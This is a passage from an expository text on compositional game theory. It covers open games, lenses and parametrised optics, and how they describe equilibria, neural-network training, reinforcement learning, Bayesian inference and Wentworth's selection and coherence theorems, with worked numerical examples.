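An open game is a piece of a game that includes these connections. Hedges (2016) developed the idea in full in *Towards compositional game theory*, and Ghani and colleagues gave a simpler version that uses only sets and functions.

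### Why selection functions were not enough

The sequential product combines players who move in turn, but it first requires a single outcome function for the whole game. Suppose the owner of the petrol station buys fuel from a refinery that also chooses its prices. To include the refinery, we have to write a new outcome function for all three players. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, objects that the first player's utility function then comes from outside the model, although in practice the rest of the game determines it.

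A group's behaviour is also hard to predict from what its members would do separately. Each player in the prisoner's dilemma maximises their own payoff, but the pair does not act as a maximiser, since one person choosing for both would have them cooperate. Hedges blames such effects for the small size of models in game theory, while programmers routinely build software with millions of lines out of smaller parts. Bolt compares ordinary games to guns made before interchangeable parts, when each component fitted only one gun.

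Hedges's remedy is to describe each piece by what it would do in every possible environment. The descriptions of the two prisoners then cover how they behave together, because each prisoner's possible environments include the other. A selection function describes one player this way, and *String diagrams for game theory* (2015) does the same for a whole game, including the condition for equilibrium. Hedges worked out most of the theory in two weeks in February 2015, using programs to test the definitions before writing them down as mathematics.

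### Lenses

Information flows through an open game in both directions. A lens from (X, S) to (Y, R) describes such a flow with two functions:

get: X→Y  and  put: X×R→S

Suppose an importer buys wine at x euros a bottle and offers it to a shop at get(x) = x + 2. If the shop orders r bottles, the importer pays the vineyard put(x, r) = x·r euros. The function put takes x as well as r because the number of bottles alone does not determine the payment.

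The shop can be a second lens, which sells a bottle for €3 more than it cost and orders as many bottles as its customers want. The two lenses fit together because the shop takes in the price the importer sends out and sends back the order the importer needs. If the vineyard charges €5, the importer charges €7 and the shop charges €10. If customers want four bottles at that price, the shop orders four and the importer pays the vineyard €20. To join two lenses into a new one, we run their get functions in order and then their put functions in reverse order.

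### What an open game contains

The importer and the shop follow fixed rules. To get a game, we let both functions depend on a strategy, and add a condition that determines which strategies are acceptable. An open game from (X, S) to (Y, R) has four parts:

- a set Σ of strategies, or of strategy profiles if the game contains several players
- a play function P: Σ×X→Y, which turns a strategy and an observation into a move
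- a coutility function C: Σ×X×R→S, which determines the feedback to earlier players
- a best-response condition, which determines, in each context, which strategies are best responses to which

X is now the set of possible observations, and Y is the set of moves. A context is now a pair (x, k), where x is the observation and k: Y→R gives the payoff each move would lead to. Earlier, we called k alone the context. A strategy is an equilibrium in a context if it is a best response to itself. The payoffs need not be numbers.

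Coutility is a payoff that one piece of a game passes back to an earlier piece. In an example from Ghani and colleagues, someone gives money to a friend who knows about champagne so that the friend can buy them a bottle. The friend buys one and hands it over. The bottle is the friend's coutility and the first person's payoff.

Any multi-valued selection function δ: (Y→R)→P(Y) gives a single-player open game from (X, 1) to (Y, R). The set 1 has one element, so the player passes nothing back. The strategies are the functions σ: X→Y, and σ is an equilibrium in the context (x, k) exactly when σ(x) ∈ δ(k). If the player has nothing to observe, a strategy is just a move, and the equilibria are the moves in δ(k).

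Suppose the commuter hears on the radio whether the train drivers are on strike and then chooses a route. She has 3 × 3 = 9 strategies, since she can choose any of the three routes for strike days and any for other days. Today there is no strike, and she would be on time by train or bicycle but not by bus. If she only cares about being on time, six of the nine strategies are equilibria, because an equilibrium strategy must choose the train or the bicycle when there is no strike but can choose any route for strike days, even the train.

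### Joining two games in sequence

Let G be an open game from (X, S) to (Y, R), and H one from (Y, R) to (Z, Q). The moves of G are the observations of H, and the coutility of H is the payoff of G. A strategy for the joined game is a pair (σ, τ), with σ for G and τ for H. To test whether it is an equilibrium in a context (x, k), where k: Z→Q, we proceed as follows:

1. Run G on the observation x. This gives the move y = P_G(σ, x), which H observes.
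2. Check that τ is an equilibrium of H in the context (y, k). Since H comes last, it faces the original k.
3. Build a new function k′: Y→R for G. For each move y′ that G could make, run H forwards to get z = P_H(τ, y′), look up the payoff k(z), and send it back through H. This gives k′(y′) = C_H(τ, y′, k(z)).
4. Check that σ is an equilibrium of G in the context (x, k′).

The function k′ depends on τ, so the players in G face a context that the players in H help to create. Two games can also run side by side. Each one's k then comes from holding the other's strategy fixed. When the players each make one choice simultaneously, the equilibria are the selection equilibria.

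Researchers usually draw open games as boxes joined by wires. Moves flow forwards along some wires, and payoffs flow backwards along others. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) describes the backward wires as counterfactual reasoning about how the environment might react to a move. A forward wire may bend back, so that a later result becomes the payoff an earlier player reasons about. No wire may bend the other way, because players reason about the future in a way that they don't reason about the past.

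### A threat that the rule accepts

Earlier we used backward induction to solve this game, in which player 2 sees player 1's move before replying:

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| L | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| R | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |

Let G be player 1, who observes nothing and chooses L or R. Let H be player 2, who observes that move, replies, keeps the second payoff and sends the first back to player 1. The function k is the payoff table. Player 2 has four strategies, and for each of them step 3 gives player 1 a different k′:

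| Player 2's reply to L | Reply to R | k′(L) | k′(R) | Player 1 chooses | Is player 2's reply to that move best? | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l | l | 3 | 1 | L | yes | yes |
| l | r | 3 | 2 | L | yes | yes |
| r | l | 0 | 1 | R | no | no |
| r | r | 0 | 2 | R | yes | yes |

Backward induction gives only the second row. The last row is the threat described earlier, in which player 2 would reply r to either move.

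The rule accepts this threat because step 2 checks player 2's strategy only at the move player 1 actually makes, which is R, and r is the best reply to R. Step 3 uses player 2's reply to L to calculate k′(L) = 0, but no step checks whether player 2 would want to make that reply. In the first row, player 2's reply to R is also unchecked. Player 2 would answer R with l and get 2 instead of 3, but this does not change what player 1 does. The sequential product avoids this problem because it applies player 2's selection function after every move player 1 could make.

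Ghani and colleagues designed the rule to give Nash equilibria, which can include such threats. They proved that it gives exactly the Nash equilibria for games in which maximising players move in turn and see all earlier moves.

### Attempts to exclude threats

Hedges also proposed a stronger rule, requiring τ to be an equilibrium of H after every move that some strategy of G could produce. Player 2's strategy must then be best after both L and R, which leaves only the second row. Hedges did not require τ to be best after every element of Y, because G may be unable to produce some of them. For example, if an earlier piece sends two copies of one signal, the next player never observes two different signals.

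Backward induction works for open games under the stronger rule. Suppose each piece has a solution, a function that takes k and returns a strategy that is an equilibrium whatever the observation. We first apply H's solution to the original k, then use the resulting τ to build k′, and apply G's solution to k′. In the example, H's solution returns "l after L, r after R", so k′(L) = 3 and k′(R) = 2, and G's solution returns L. Composing a solution with the play function gives a function of type (Y→R)→(X→Y), which is a selection function for a player who also makes an observation.

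The stronger rule fails when some players move at the same time. Suppose two managers each give an order to their own assistant, and neither assistant hears the other manager's order. We can join each manager to their assistant and put the two pairs side by side, or we can put the managers side by side, do the same with the assistants, and then join the two groups. These should be the same game, but the rule treats them differently if assistant 1 does well only by matching manager 2's order. In the first version, assistant 1 only has to match the order manager 2 actually gives. In the second, assistant 1's strategy must be best whatever manager 2 orders, which is impossible without hearing the order.

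Hedges had originally claimed that the two constructions always agree, until the thesis examiners noticed a missing step in the proof.

When players randomise, the stronger rule can also leave a game without an equilibrium, even where Nash's theorem guarantees an ordinary one. In a counterexample from the thesis, player 1 lays down one visible coin and one hidden coin, and player 2 wins by calling the opposite of the hidden one. The stronger rule requires player 2's strategy to be best against every way of laying the coins. No strategy meets this requirement, because player 1 could always hide the side that player 2 is likely to call.

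Hedges came to think that the stronger rule was wrong, and suggested adding a list of subgames to the definition of an open game so that one could check each subgame separately. Bolt's 2019 thesis still lists subgame perfection as further work, and the definition Ghani uses in 2025 again checks H only after the move G actually makes. One therefore cannot rely on the basic rule for joining pieces to exclude threats from a game with both sequential and simultaneous moves.

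### Chance and hidden information

Players in Hedges's thesis could randomise but could not learn from what they observed. Hedges left open how to model this learning, partly because Bayes' theorem does not determine what a player should believe after seeing something that had probability zero.

Suppose the commuter sometimes hears a rumour of a strike. In 100 typical mornings, 15 have both a rumour and a strike, 10 have only a rumour, 5 have only a strike, and 70 have neither. The train is on time unless there is a strike, and the bus is on time with probability 0.5. After a rumour, the chance of a strike is 15/25, so the train is on time with probability 0.4 and she should take the bus. If she hears no rumour, the chance of a strike is only 5/75, so she should take the train.

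A context that gave only the separate probabilities, 0.25 for a rumour and 0.2 for a strike, would lose the connection between them. The train would seem to be on time with probability 0.8 whether or not she heard a rumour. Bolt therefore adds a hidden state to the context, in this case whether there is a strike. This state can be correlated with what the player observes and can also affect the payoff. Bolt expected to need only a slight change to the types of open games, but finding the first working definition took about six months.

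Bolt's Bayesian open games cover decisions under risk. They also cover signalling games, in which one player's move reveals something about what that player knows, and correlated equilibria, in which players act on private random signals that are correlated.

### Game trees and players

Economists usually describe games with several moves as trees, in which each branching point belongs to a player. Open games originally had no way to record that two decisions belong to the same player. Suppose a traveller decides whether to buy a plane ticket and, separately, whether to book a hotel. Doing both is worth 2, doing neither is worth 1, and doing only one is worth 0. If we model the decisions as two single-player open games, doing neither is an equilibrium because changing either decision alone lowers the payoff, even though a real traveller would change both.

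Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021) solve this in *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*. They first build the flow of moves and payoffs without any preferences, then group the decisions that belong to each player, and finally give each player one selection function covering all of that player's decisions. The traveller's argmax now compares all four combinations and returns only "ticket and hotel".

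Capucci and colleagues use the same method for hidden moves. Suppose player 2 in the game above can no longer see whether player 1 chose L or R. The tree still has two places where player 2 might be, so the translation at first gives player 2 four strategies. Capucci and colleagues then add a lens that copies a single choice by player 2 to both places. This leaves "always l" and "always r", the first and last rows of the table. Both still give equilibria, but choosing r is no longer a threat, since player 2 cannot make the reply depend on player 1's move.

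Capucci and colleagues proved that the translation preserves exactly the Nash equilibria of any finite game tree, with or without hidden moves. They left subgame perfection to future work.

The translation needs an operator that lets earlier moves determine which part of the game comes next. The software *Open Games in Haskell*, by Hedges, Zahn, Videla and Visscher, already had limited versions of this operator. Software is useful here because even small open games are tedious to work out by hand. Hedges imagines an economist who loads existing models of several markets, connects them on a screen, and checks whether a proposed set of strategies is an equilibrium. Hedges conjectures that this check would take time proportional to the size of the model, but expects that finding an equilibrium would still be slow. The early prototype always used the weaker joining rule because the stronger one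 requires checking all the strategies of the earlier players.

### What an open game adds to a selection function

A selection function describes which moves an agent accepts, given the payoff of every move. An open game also describes what the agent can observe, what it would do after each observation, and what it passes back to others. We can then ask how changing one agent changes another's context, which we cannot do with the first agent's selection function alone.

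Games translated from trees make little use of coutility, as Capucci and colleagues point out. Hedges gives a more interesting use of it, in which someone makes the same kind of decision in every round and values later payoffs less. Each round receives the total value of all later rounds, multiplies it by a discount factor, adds its own payoff and passes the result back. Suppose the factor is ½ and three rounds pay 4, 2 and 8. Round 3 passes back 8, round 2 passes back 2 + ½ × 8 = 6, and the total at round 1 is 4 + ½ × 6 = 7. The same open game can describe every round because it does not depend on the round's number or the length of the game.

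Discounting also keeps errors small, which matters when payoffs are uncertain. Ghani counts a strategy as approximately acceptable if it would be acceptable after changing the payoffs by at most ε. In the two-player game, if player 2 would make the best reply to either move, player 1 gets 3 from L and 2 from R. With ε = 0.5, R becomes approximately acceptable, because changing each payoff by 0.5 can make both 2.5. Ghani proves that every approximate equilibrium of a joined game is also an equilibrium of the game we get by joining approximate versions of its parts. The proof requires that no piece enlarges differences between payoffs as it passes them back, so a piece may halve the differences but not double them.

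These extra details come with strong assumptions. Player 1's k′ contains player 2's actual strategy, and Hedges assumes that every player knows the whole structure of the game. Hedges also admits that allowing arbitrary selection functions rules out some ordinary tools. For example, a dominated strategy has no general definition, because defining one requires a ranking of outcomes.

We cannot tell from the type (X, S)→(Y, R) whether something is an agent either. The importer who always adds €2 is an open game of this type, with a single strategy that is always an equilibrium. When a game has no connections left to the outside, we cannot even tell from its type how many players it contains. *Towards Functorial Language-Games* (2018) describes such a closed game only by its set of strategy profiles and the subset that are equilibria.

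Ghani and colleagues compare the prisoner's dilemma with a game in which one person picks a number from 1 to 4 and wants the highest. Both games have four strategy profiles, and in each game one profile is the best response to every profile: "both defect" in the first and "4" in the second. Their definition treats open games as equal if they differ only in the names of their strategies, so these two games are equal. They regard this as a technical side effect that one can avoid by recording the renaming. Capucci and colleagues add groupings that also separate the two games, but the modeller has to supply them, because the equilibria do not determine which decisions belong to whom.

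## Controlled two-way processes: games, learning and inference in one formalism

*Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, by Capucci and colleagues, describes processes that exchange information both ways with an environment while a controller sets a parameter and receives feedback on it. For example, a business might import wine from a vineyard and offer it to a shop, which together form its environment. The importer has nothing to decide if the markup is always 2 euros a bottle, but if somebody chooses the markup and keeps the profit, that person is the controller, the markup is the parameter, and the profit is the feedback. Cybernetics is the study of control through feedback, and category theory is the mathematics of how processes such as functions join together. The paper applies its framework to games and neural networks, and other work covers reinforcement learning and Bayesian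 inference.

### A lens with a third port

With a markup of m euros and an order of r bottles from the shop, the two functions of the importer's lens become:

get(m, x) = x + m  
put(m, x, r) = (m·r, x·r)

The first entry of put is the profit, which goes to whoever set m, and the second is the payment to the vineyard. In general, a parametrised lens has the functions

get: P×X→Y  and  put: P×X×R→Q×S

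where P is the set of parameters and Q is the set of possible feedback on them.

Let the shop add a markup of n euros. Joining the two businesses gives a parametrised lens whose parameter is the pair (m, n) and whose feedback is a pair of profits. If the vineyard charges €5, m = 2 and n = 3, the shop charges €10. When customers buy four bottles, the importer earns €8, the shop earns €12 and the vineyard gets €20. If we joined a hundred businesses, the parameter would be a list of a hundred markups, and the rule for joining lenses would send each profit to the right controller. The businesses still exchange only prices and orders, so the shop cannot tell how much of the importer's €7 price is markup.

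We can also attach a lens to the parameter port, an operation Capucci and colleagues call reparametrisation. Suppose one company buys both businesses and cares only about their total profit. The lens passes the two markups forward unchanged and adds the two profits on the way back. Another lens could copy a single markup to both businesses.

Capucci and colleagues use a more general version of the lens called an optic. The put function of a lens receives the original input x, while the backward pass of an optic receives a memory, of any type, saved by the forward pass. This adds nothing for ordinary functions, because the forward pass can save x, but it matters when chance is involved. If the importer tosses a coin to choose between adding €2 and adding €3, the backward pass needs the result of the toss to calculate the profit, and x does not contain it. Two optics count as the same if they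 differ only in how they encode the memory, for example in euros or in cents. A parametrised optic is an optic with a parameter port.

### A neural network with one weight

A neural network layer is a process of this type. Its weights are its parameter, and the feedback gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2024) works this out in detail, extending *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (2021).

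For example, a layer might multiply its input x by a single weight w. It should return 6 when the input is 2, so the ideal weight is 3, but the weight starts at 1.

1. **Forward pass.** The prediction is 1 × 2 = 2.
2. **Loss.** Half the squared error is ½(2 − 6)² = 8. The slope of the loss with respect to the prediction is 2 − 6 = −4, so raising the prediction slightly lowers the loss by four times as much.
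3. **Backward pass.** The layer converts this into a slope for the weight, 2 × (−4) = −8, and a slope for the input, 1 × (−4) = −4.
4. **Update.** With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent replaces the weight with 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8.

The new prediction is 3.6 and the loss falls to 2.88.

The layer is the parametrised lens with get(w, x) = w·x and put(w, x, g) = (x·g, w·g), where g is the slope it receives. Cruttwell and colleagues point out that this lens cannot learn by itself, because it takes in a change to the prediction rather than the right answer and returns a change to the weight rather than a new weight. The loss function turns the right answer into a slope. Gradient descent, itself a lens on the parameter port, passes the weight forward unchanged and uses the slope for the weight to calculate a new one on the way back.

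In a network with several layers, each layer passes the slope for its input back to the layer before it. This is backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients, and it is the ordinary rule for joining lenses. Suppose a second layer multiplies the first layer's output by v = 2, so the prediction is 4, the loss is 2 and the slope is −2. The slope for v is the first layer's output times this slope, or 2 × (−2) = −4. The second layer passes v × (−2) = −4 back to the first, where the slope for w is 2 × (−4) = −8. Gradient descent then changes v to 2.4 and w to 1.8. Either change alone would reduce the loss to 0.72, but together they raise it to about 3.5. This happens because each slope is calculated with the other weight held fixed, much as a player's unilateral context holds the other players' choices fixed. A smaller learning rate avoids the problem here.

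Which part of the system learns depends on where we attach the optimiser. In the one-weight example, the slope for the input was −4. If we keep the weight at 1 and update the input instead, the input becomes 2.4 and the prediction moves closer to 6. This is called deep dreaming, and people use it to find, for example, a picture that a network classifies strongly as a cat.

Not every parameter has a controller that optimizes it. Cruttwell and colleagues also treat the correct answer as a parameter of the loss function, but in ordinary training it comes from the data.

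Two controllers can also use the same signal in opposite ways. Capucci and colleagues' example is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes fake images and a discriminator gives each image a score. The discriminator should learn to give fakes a high score and real images a low one, while the generator should learn to make fakes that score low. In a simplified version, each image is a single number, and the discriminator multiplies it by d = 3 to get the score. If the generator outputs 2, the fake scores 6. The slope of this score is 3 with respect to the generator's output and 2 with respect to d. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent lowers the output to 1.7, and gradient ascent would raise d to 3.2.

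The discriminator must also evaluate real images, so it appears in the diagram twice. A lens on the parameter port gives both copies the same d and adds their slopes, which engineers call weight tying. If the real image is 1, the copy that evaluates it contributes a slope of −1, because training should lower the discriminator's output for real images. The total slope is 2 − 1 = 1, so d rises only to 3.1.

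### A game with the same wiring

For a game, we take the parameter to be a strategy and the feedback to be a reward, and we put a selection function on the parameter port. Suppose the vineyard charges €5 a bottle, and customers buy on average 14 − p bottles a day when the shop's price is p. With markups m and n, the price is 5 + m + n, so they buy 9 − m − n bottles. The whole process then reduces to a function from pairs of markups to pairs of profits:

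K(m, n) = (m(9 − m − n), n(9 − m − n))

This is a context, so a selection function can take it as input. If each business maximises its own profit, we use the Nash product of two argmaxes, which returns the selection equilibria. The importer's profit is highest at m = (9 − n)/2 and the shop's at n = (9 − m)/2, so the only equilibrium is m = n = 3. They sell three bottles a day and earn €9 each.

If a single company owns both businesses, it can maximise their total profit, which is t(9 − t) for a total markup of t. The best total markup is €4.50, which earns €20.25 a day instead of €18 and lowers the shop's price from €11 to €9.50. Capucci and colleagues make the same change to the prisoner's dilemma. A single player who makes both choices to maximise the total payoff cooperates twice.

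We can describe the single owner by attaching the lens that adds the profits and then applying ordinary argmax or, equivalently, by leaving the process unchanged and using a selection function that accepts the pairs with the highest total profit. We cannot obtain the owner's choices from the Nash product of the two businesses' selection functions, which is why Capucci and colleagues add selection functions last when they translate game trees. In *Bayesian open games* (2019), by contrast, an agent is itself an open game with its own rule for which strategies are acceptable, so joining two of them gives two agents.

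A parametrised lens with a selection function determines an open game. The play and coutility functions stay the same, and a strategy is an equilibrium if the selection function accepts it in K. Capucci and colleagues note that an open game does not determine the lens and selection function in return. The open game does not record the rewards, so if the businesses maximise profit, doubling every profit gives the same open game.

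Some open games do not come from any parametrised lens with a selection function. For example, we can define a game in which the importer always adds €2, and this counts as an equilibrium only if a markup of €4 would have sold at least one bottle. The definition of an open game allows this because the best-response condition can depend on what every possible price would lead to. But K gives only the result of the importer's one available strategy, so no selection function on K can reproduce the condition.

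Here are the two examples side by side:

| | Layer with one weight | Importer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | input → prediction | price paid → price charged |
| Feedback from the next process | slope for the prediction | number of bottles ordered |
| Parameter | weight | markup |
| Feedback on the parameter | slope for the weight | profit |
| Controller | gradient descent | argmax |
| What the controller needs | the slope at the current weight | the profit from every markup |
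| What the controller returns | one new weight | all acceptable markups |

The last two rows show a real difference. Gradient descent describes how a parameter changes, while a selection function specifies which parameters are acceptable but not how to find them. Gradient descent also could not use the importer's feedback, because a profit of €8 does not indicate whether to raise or lower the markup.

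### Reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2024) extend the framework to programs that learn from rewards over time. Suppose a courier drives back and forth between towns A and B, earning €1 on each trip from A and €3 on each trip from B, and gives each fare half the weight of the one before it. The value of being in a town is the weighted total of all fares from then on. One way to estimate the two values is to start both at zero and repeatedly apply the Bellman update, which replaces each town's estimate with the fare from that town plus half the estimate for the other town.

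| Updates | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 4.25 |
| Exact value | 3.33 | 4.67 |

The larger of the two errors halves with every update. The Bellman update comes from an optic. Its forward pass maps a town to the next town and stores the fare, and its backward pass takes an estimate v for the next town and returns the fare plus ½v. Joining this optic to the current estimates gives the improved estimates.

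The courier can now choose between driving to the other town and staying put. To find the better action, the courier must look up and compare the estimates for both towns. An optic sends out one value and gets one back, so it cannot make this comparison, and Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto conclude that the policy improvement step does not come from an optic in this way. That step is an argmax over actions, in a context that gives the long-run value of each one, so the part of the algorithm that makes the choice is again a selection function.

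The same issue distinguishes two standard algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning. Both keep a table Q of the estimated value of each action in each state. Suppose an action earns 2 and leads to a state with two actions, whose estimates are 6 and 10. The program, which sometimes explores, takes the one with 6. With a discount factor of ½, SARSA moves its estimate for the earlier action towards 2 + ½ × 6 = 5. Q-learning uses the highest estimate instead, so its target is 2 + ½ × 10 = 7. A parametrised lens can calculate SARSA's target because SARSA looks up only one entry, whereas Q-learning has to compare entries.

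An optic makes only one forward pass and one backward pass, so repeated interaction needs extra structure. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto add a starting point and an iterator, a rule that combines the latest feedback with a stored memory to produce the next input. For the layer with one weight, the starting point is w = 1, the memory is the current weight, and the iterator subtracts a tenth of the slope from that weight. The weight goes from 1 to 1.8, 2.28 and 2.568, and approaches 3. The environment also needs an iterator, because each action can change the state in which the next one takes place.

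Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto's complete model of a learner contains one controlled process inside another. The table Q is the parameter of a process that produces a policy, and the policy is the parameter of a process that acts in the environment. If the actions don't affect the environment, the same diagram describes learning from recorded data. If only one action is available, the diagram describes pure prediction, and they suggest calling the learner an observer instead of an agent.

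### Inference as a game

Bayesian inference also runs in two directions. A model predicts observations from causes, and inference goes back from observations to causes. *Cyber Kittens, or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics* (Smithe, 2021) proves that a model with several steps can be inverted by inverting each step separately and joining the results in the same way as lenses.

For example, suppose the chance of a rail strike is 0.2. A strike always makes the train late, and without a strike the train is late with probability 0.25. A colleague who takes this train is late for work with probability 0.9 if the train is late and 0.4 if it is not. One morning the colleague is late.

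1. Going forward, the probability that the train is late is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.
2. Going back from the colleague to the train, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24) = 0.6 that the train was late.
3. Going back from the train to the strike, half of all late trains are late because of a strike (0.2 / 0.4), and no train is on time during one. The probability of a strike is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

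Applying Bayes' theorem to the whole model at once gives the same answer. The backward pass here depends on a probability distribution over the causes, which the forward pass supplies for each step.

Exact calculations like this become too expensive in large models. Smithe (2022), in *Compositional Active Inference I*, therefore pairs the lens with a fitness function, which measures how well an approximate backward pass does in a given context, and calls the pair a statistical game. A common fitness function is the free energy. For an observation y and a guess q about the causes, it is

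F(q) = E_q[−log p(y | cause)] + D(q, prior)

where E_q is the average under q and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The free energy is lowest when q is the exact answer, and otherwise exceeds this minimum by the divergence between q and the exact answer. In the example, giving the strike a probability of 0.3 yields a free energy of 0.51, and giving it 0.5 yields 0.60. One can calculate both numbers without knowing that 0.3 is right, which is why the free energy is useful.

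A statistical game specifies what counts as a good guess but not how a system finds one. *Cyber Kittens* defines a cybernetic system as a statistical game together with a dynamical system that plays it. In each context, the dynamical system must have a fixed point (a state it never leaves once there) that maximises fitness. Smithe gives two frameworks that meet the definition, one from neuroscience and one from machine learning, so very different dynamical systems can play the same kind of game.

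As written, the definition requires a good fixed point to exist but does not require the system to approach it. For example, if the layer with one weight has a learning rate of 0.6 instead of 0.1, the ideal weight of 3 is still a fixed point, but a weight that starts at 1 jumps to 5.8 and then to −0.92, moving further away each time. Smithe describes these definitions as preliminary and came to think they could be considerably more elegant.

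Smithe also argues that the theorem about inverting models step by step helps explain why connections in the cortex run in both directions. This follows only if the brain does its inference step by step. Somebody could instead memorise that the chance of a strike is 0.3 when the colleague is late and 0.05 when the colleague is on time, and would then always give the right answer without thinking about the train.

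### The same wiring with different dynamics

In *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics*, Spivak (2026) builds learning systems and mechanical systems from the same parts. Each has a lens, a parameter and a potential. The potential is the loss in learning and the potential energy in mechanics. A response rule turns the slope of the potential into a change. The modeller then chooses an "integrator", which determines what values the system stores between steps and how it updates those values.

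Suppose the potential is ½(w − 3)² and the response is half the slope, in the downhill direction. A system that stores only its position adds this response to its position at each step. A system that also stores a momentum adds the response to the momentum, then adds the momentum to the position. If both start at 1 and the momentum starts at zero, they move as follows:

| Step | Position only | Position and momentum |
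|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 2.875 | 5.125 |
| 5 | 2.9375 | 4.4375 |

The system without momentum settles at 3, while the one with momentum swings back and forth around 3. Using a system that stores only position, Spivak recovers gradient descent with backpropagation from the description of a neural network. For a chain of particles joined by springs, storing only position gives a version of the heat equation, in which differences even out. Adding momentum gives a version of the wave equation.

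Spivak also derives the standard predator-prey population equations from a single potential to which the two species respond with opposite signs, much as the generator and the discriminator respond to a single loss function. The formalism is broad enough to include a chain of springs, which few people would call an agent, because the chain has a parameter and receives feedback that changes it.

### What the wiring leaves open

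Researchers can reuse constructions because the wiring is shared. The lens that gives both copies of the discriminator the same weights closely resembles one in game theory that copies a single choice to all the positions a player cannot tell apart. The backward passes differ, since the network adds two gradients while the player receives a single reward.

Capucci and colleagues acknowledge that parametrised optics have no feedback mechanism of their own, so each application must add a controller, such as gradient descent or a selection function. *Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras* (2025) notes that a related category of learning processes also does not specify the learning method.

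The mathematics does not determine which input is the parameter. If a function takes a markup and the vineyard's price, either can be treated as the parameter and the other as coming from the environment. Making an input into a parameter only rearranges the diagram, which is part of why Capucci and colleagues attribute agency to the model of a system.

A process may also contain a controller that its diagram does not show. Suppose we train a network to choose a commuter's route from information about the day's traffic. The controller in the diagram is gradient descent. When training ends and we fix the weights, that controller is gone, leaving a function from traffic reports to routes. One trained network might have memorised a route for each report. Another might predict the arrival time for each route and take the earliest, which would put an argmax inside the network. If both always choose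 the same routes, they are the same function, and the formalism treats them as the same process. Someone who had examined the second network could add the argmax to a more detailed diagram, but the wiring of the training process does not determine which network gradient descent will produce.

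## The view that an agent's type must be derived from selection

Wentworth wants to prove which types a selection process favours across a broad class of environments, rather than choose a type for agents. The process might be natural selection, the training of a neural network, or a market that drives unprofitable traders out of business. For example, organisms that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and Wentworth asks whether a general theorem about agents explains this.

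Many selection theorems show only that for every strategy of the wrong type, some other strategy does better. They don't describe selection itself. To conclude that selection removes the worse strategy, we must also assume that the process can produce the better one and will reach it. For example, the layer with a learning rate of 0.6 never reached its ideal weight, although that weight was available.

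### Behaviour and internal structure

Some theorems concern only behaviour. A theorem of this kind might show that every route-choosing network that survives training makes the same choices as a utility maximiser, without showing whether any of these networks compares arrival times. Other theorems concern representation, meaning what an agent stores and in what form.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) shows much less than its title claims. The title states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, which suggests a result about representation. The theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible follows a deterministic policy, meaning a fixed rule without randomness. Conant and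 Ashby interpret this policy as a model of the environment, but a heater that is always on also follows a fixed rule.

Wentworth repaired the theorem by adding a memory. His regulator receives some data, stores a summary, and only later learns which task it faces. If the possible tasks vary enough, the smallest summary that still allows the best performance contains exactly the information in the Bayesian probabilities given the data. If two different news reports both leave the chance of a strike at 0.3, the regulator stores the same summary for both. This result does concern representation, but it assumes that the regulator has a memory and determines only what the memory contains.

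### What the early theorems assume

Coherence theorems show that an agent which avoids guaranteed losses behaves as if it maximises expected utility, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one ticket pays €1 if there is a strike tomorrow, another pays €1 if there isn't, and a gambler will buy or sell either ticket for €0.60. Anyone who sells the gambler both tickets receives €1.20 and pays out €1 whatever happens. To avoid a guaranteed loss, the gambler must choose two prices that add up to exactly €1, as probabilities do. But the prices need not be accurate. The gambler could price the strike ticket at €0.90 and the other at €0.10 even if strikes are rare.

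This argument assumes that the agent makes bets and wants money. In the comments on Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah points out that coherence arguments need something like a resource that the agent does not value for its own sake. A gambler who enjoyed handing over money would not mind losing 20 cents. Another commenter, DragonGod, lists three more assumptions: the agent's preferences never change, they do not depend on how it reached its present situation, and they rank every pair of options.

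Charlie Steiner objects to the coherence theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage, which treats an action as a function from states of the world to consequences. The theorem also assumes that we can combine any two actions by following one in some states and the other in the rest. "Cycle if there is a strike, and otherwise take the train" would then be available even to a commuter who has to choose before she hears the news. So the theorem gives actions a type that may not fit people. Wentworth agrees that the implicit assumptions of coherence theorems are the main reason they fail for real agents, and hopes that better theorems will replace them.

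The Kelly criterion, a rule for repeated bets, comes closer to describing selection itself. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and gamblers can bet any share of their money on heads at even odds. The table compares three gamblers who start with €100.

| Share bet each time | Average wealth multiplies each time by | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.04 | €749 |
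| 50% | 1.10 | €3.34 |
| 100% | 1.20 | €0 |

The gambler who bets everything has the highest expected wealth, but only because of a tiny chance of winning every time. Betting 20% maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and gives gamblers the highest long-run growth rate with probability 1. Wentworth finds the theorem especially interesting as a selection theorem because it only shows who ends up with most of the money, and gives no reason to want a high logarithm of wealth.

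The result again depends on specific assumptions, namely that the bets are independent and come one after another, and that gamblers can stake any share of their wealth. It also concerns only behaviour. A gambler who always bets a fifth of their money does as well as possible with this coin, even if they know nothing about logarithms.

Wentworth found another early result when he tried to apply coherence theorems to financial markets. The theorems imply that a market, which leaves no guaranteed profit for anyone to take, should behave like a single maximiser of expected utility, but economists know that markets generally do not. Wentworth attributes this to the market's internal state, which the theorems leave out. An agent with internal state can avoid guaranteed losses by acting like a committee.

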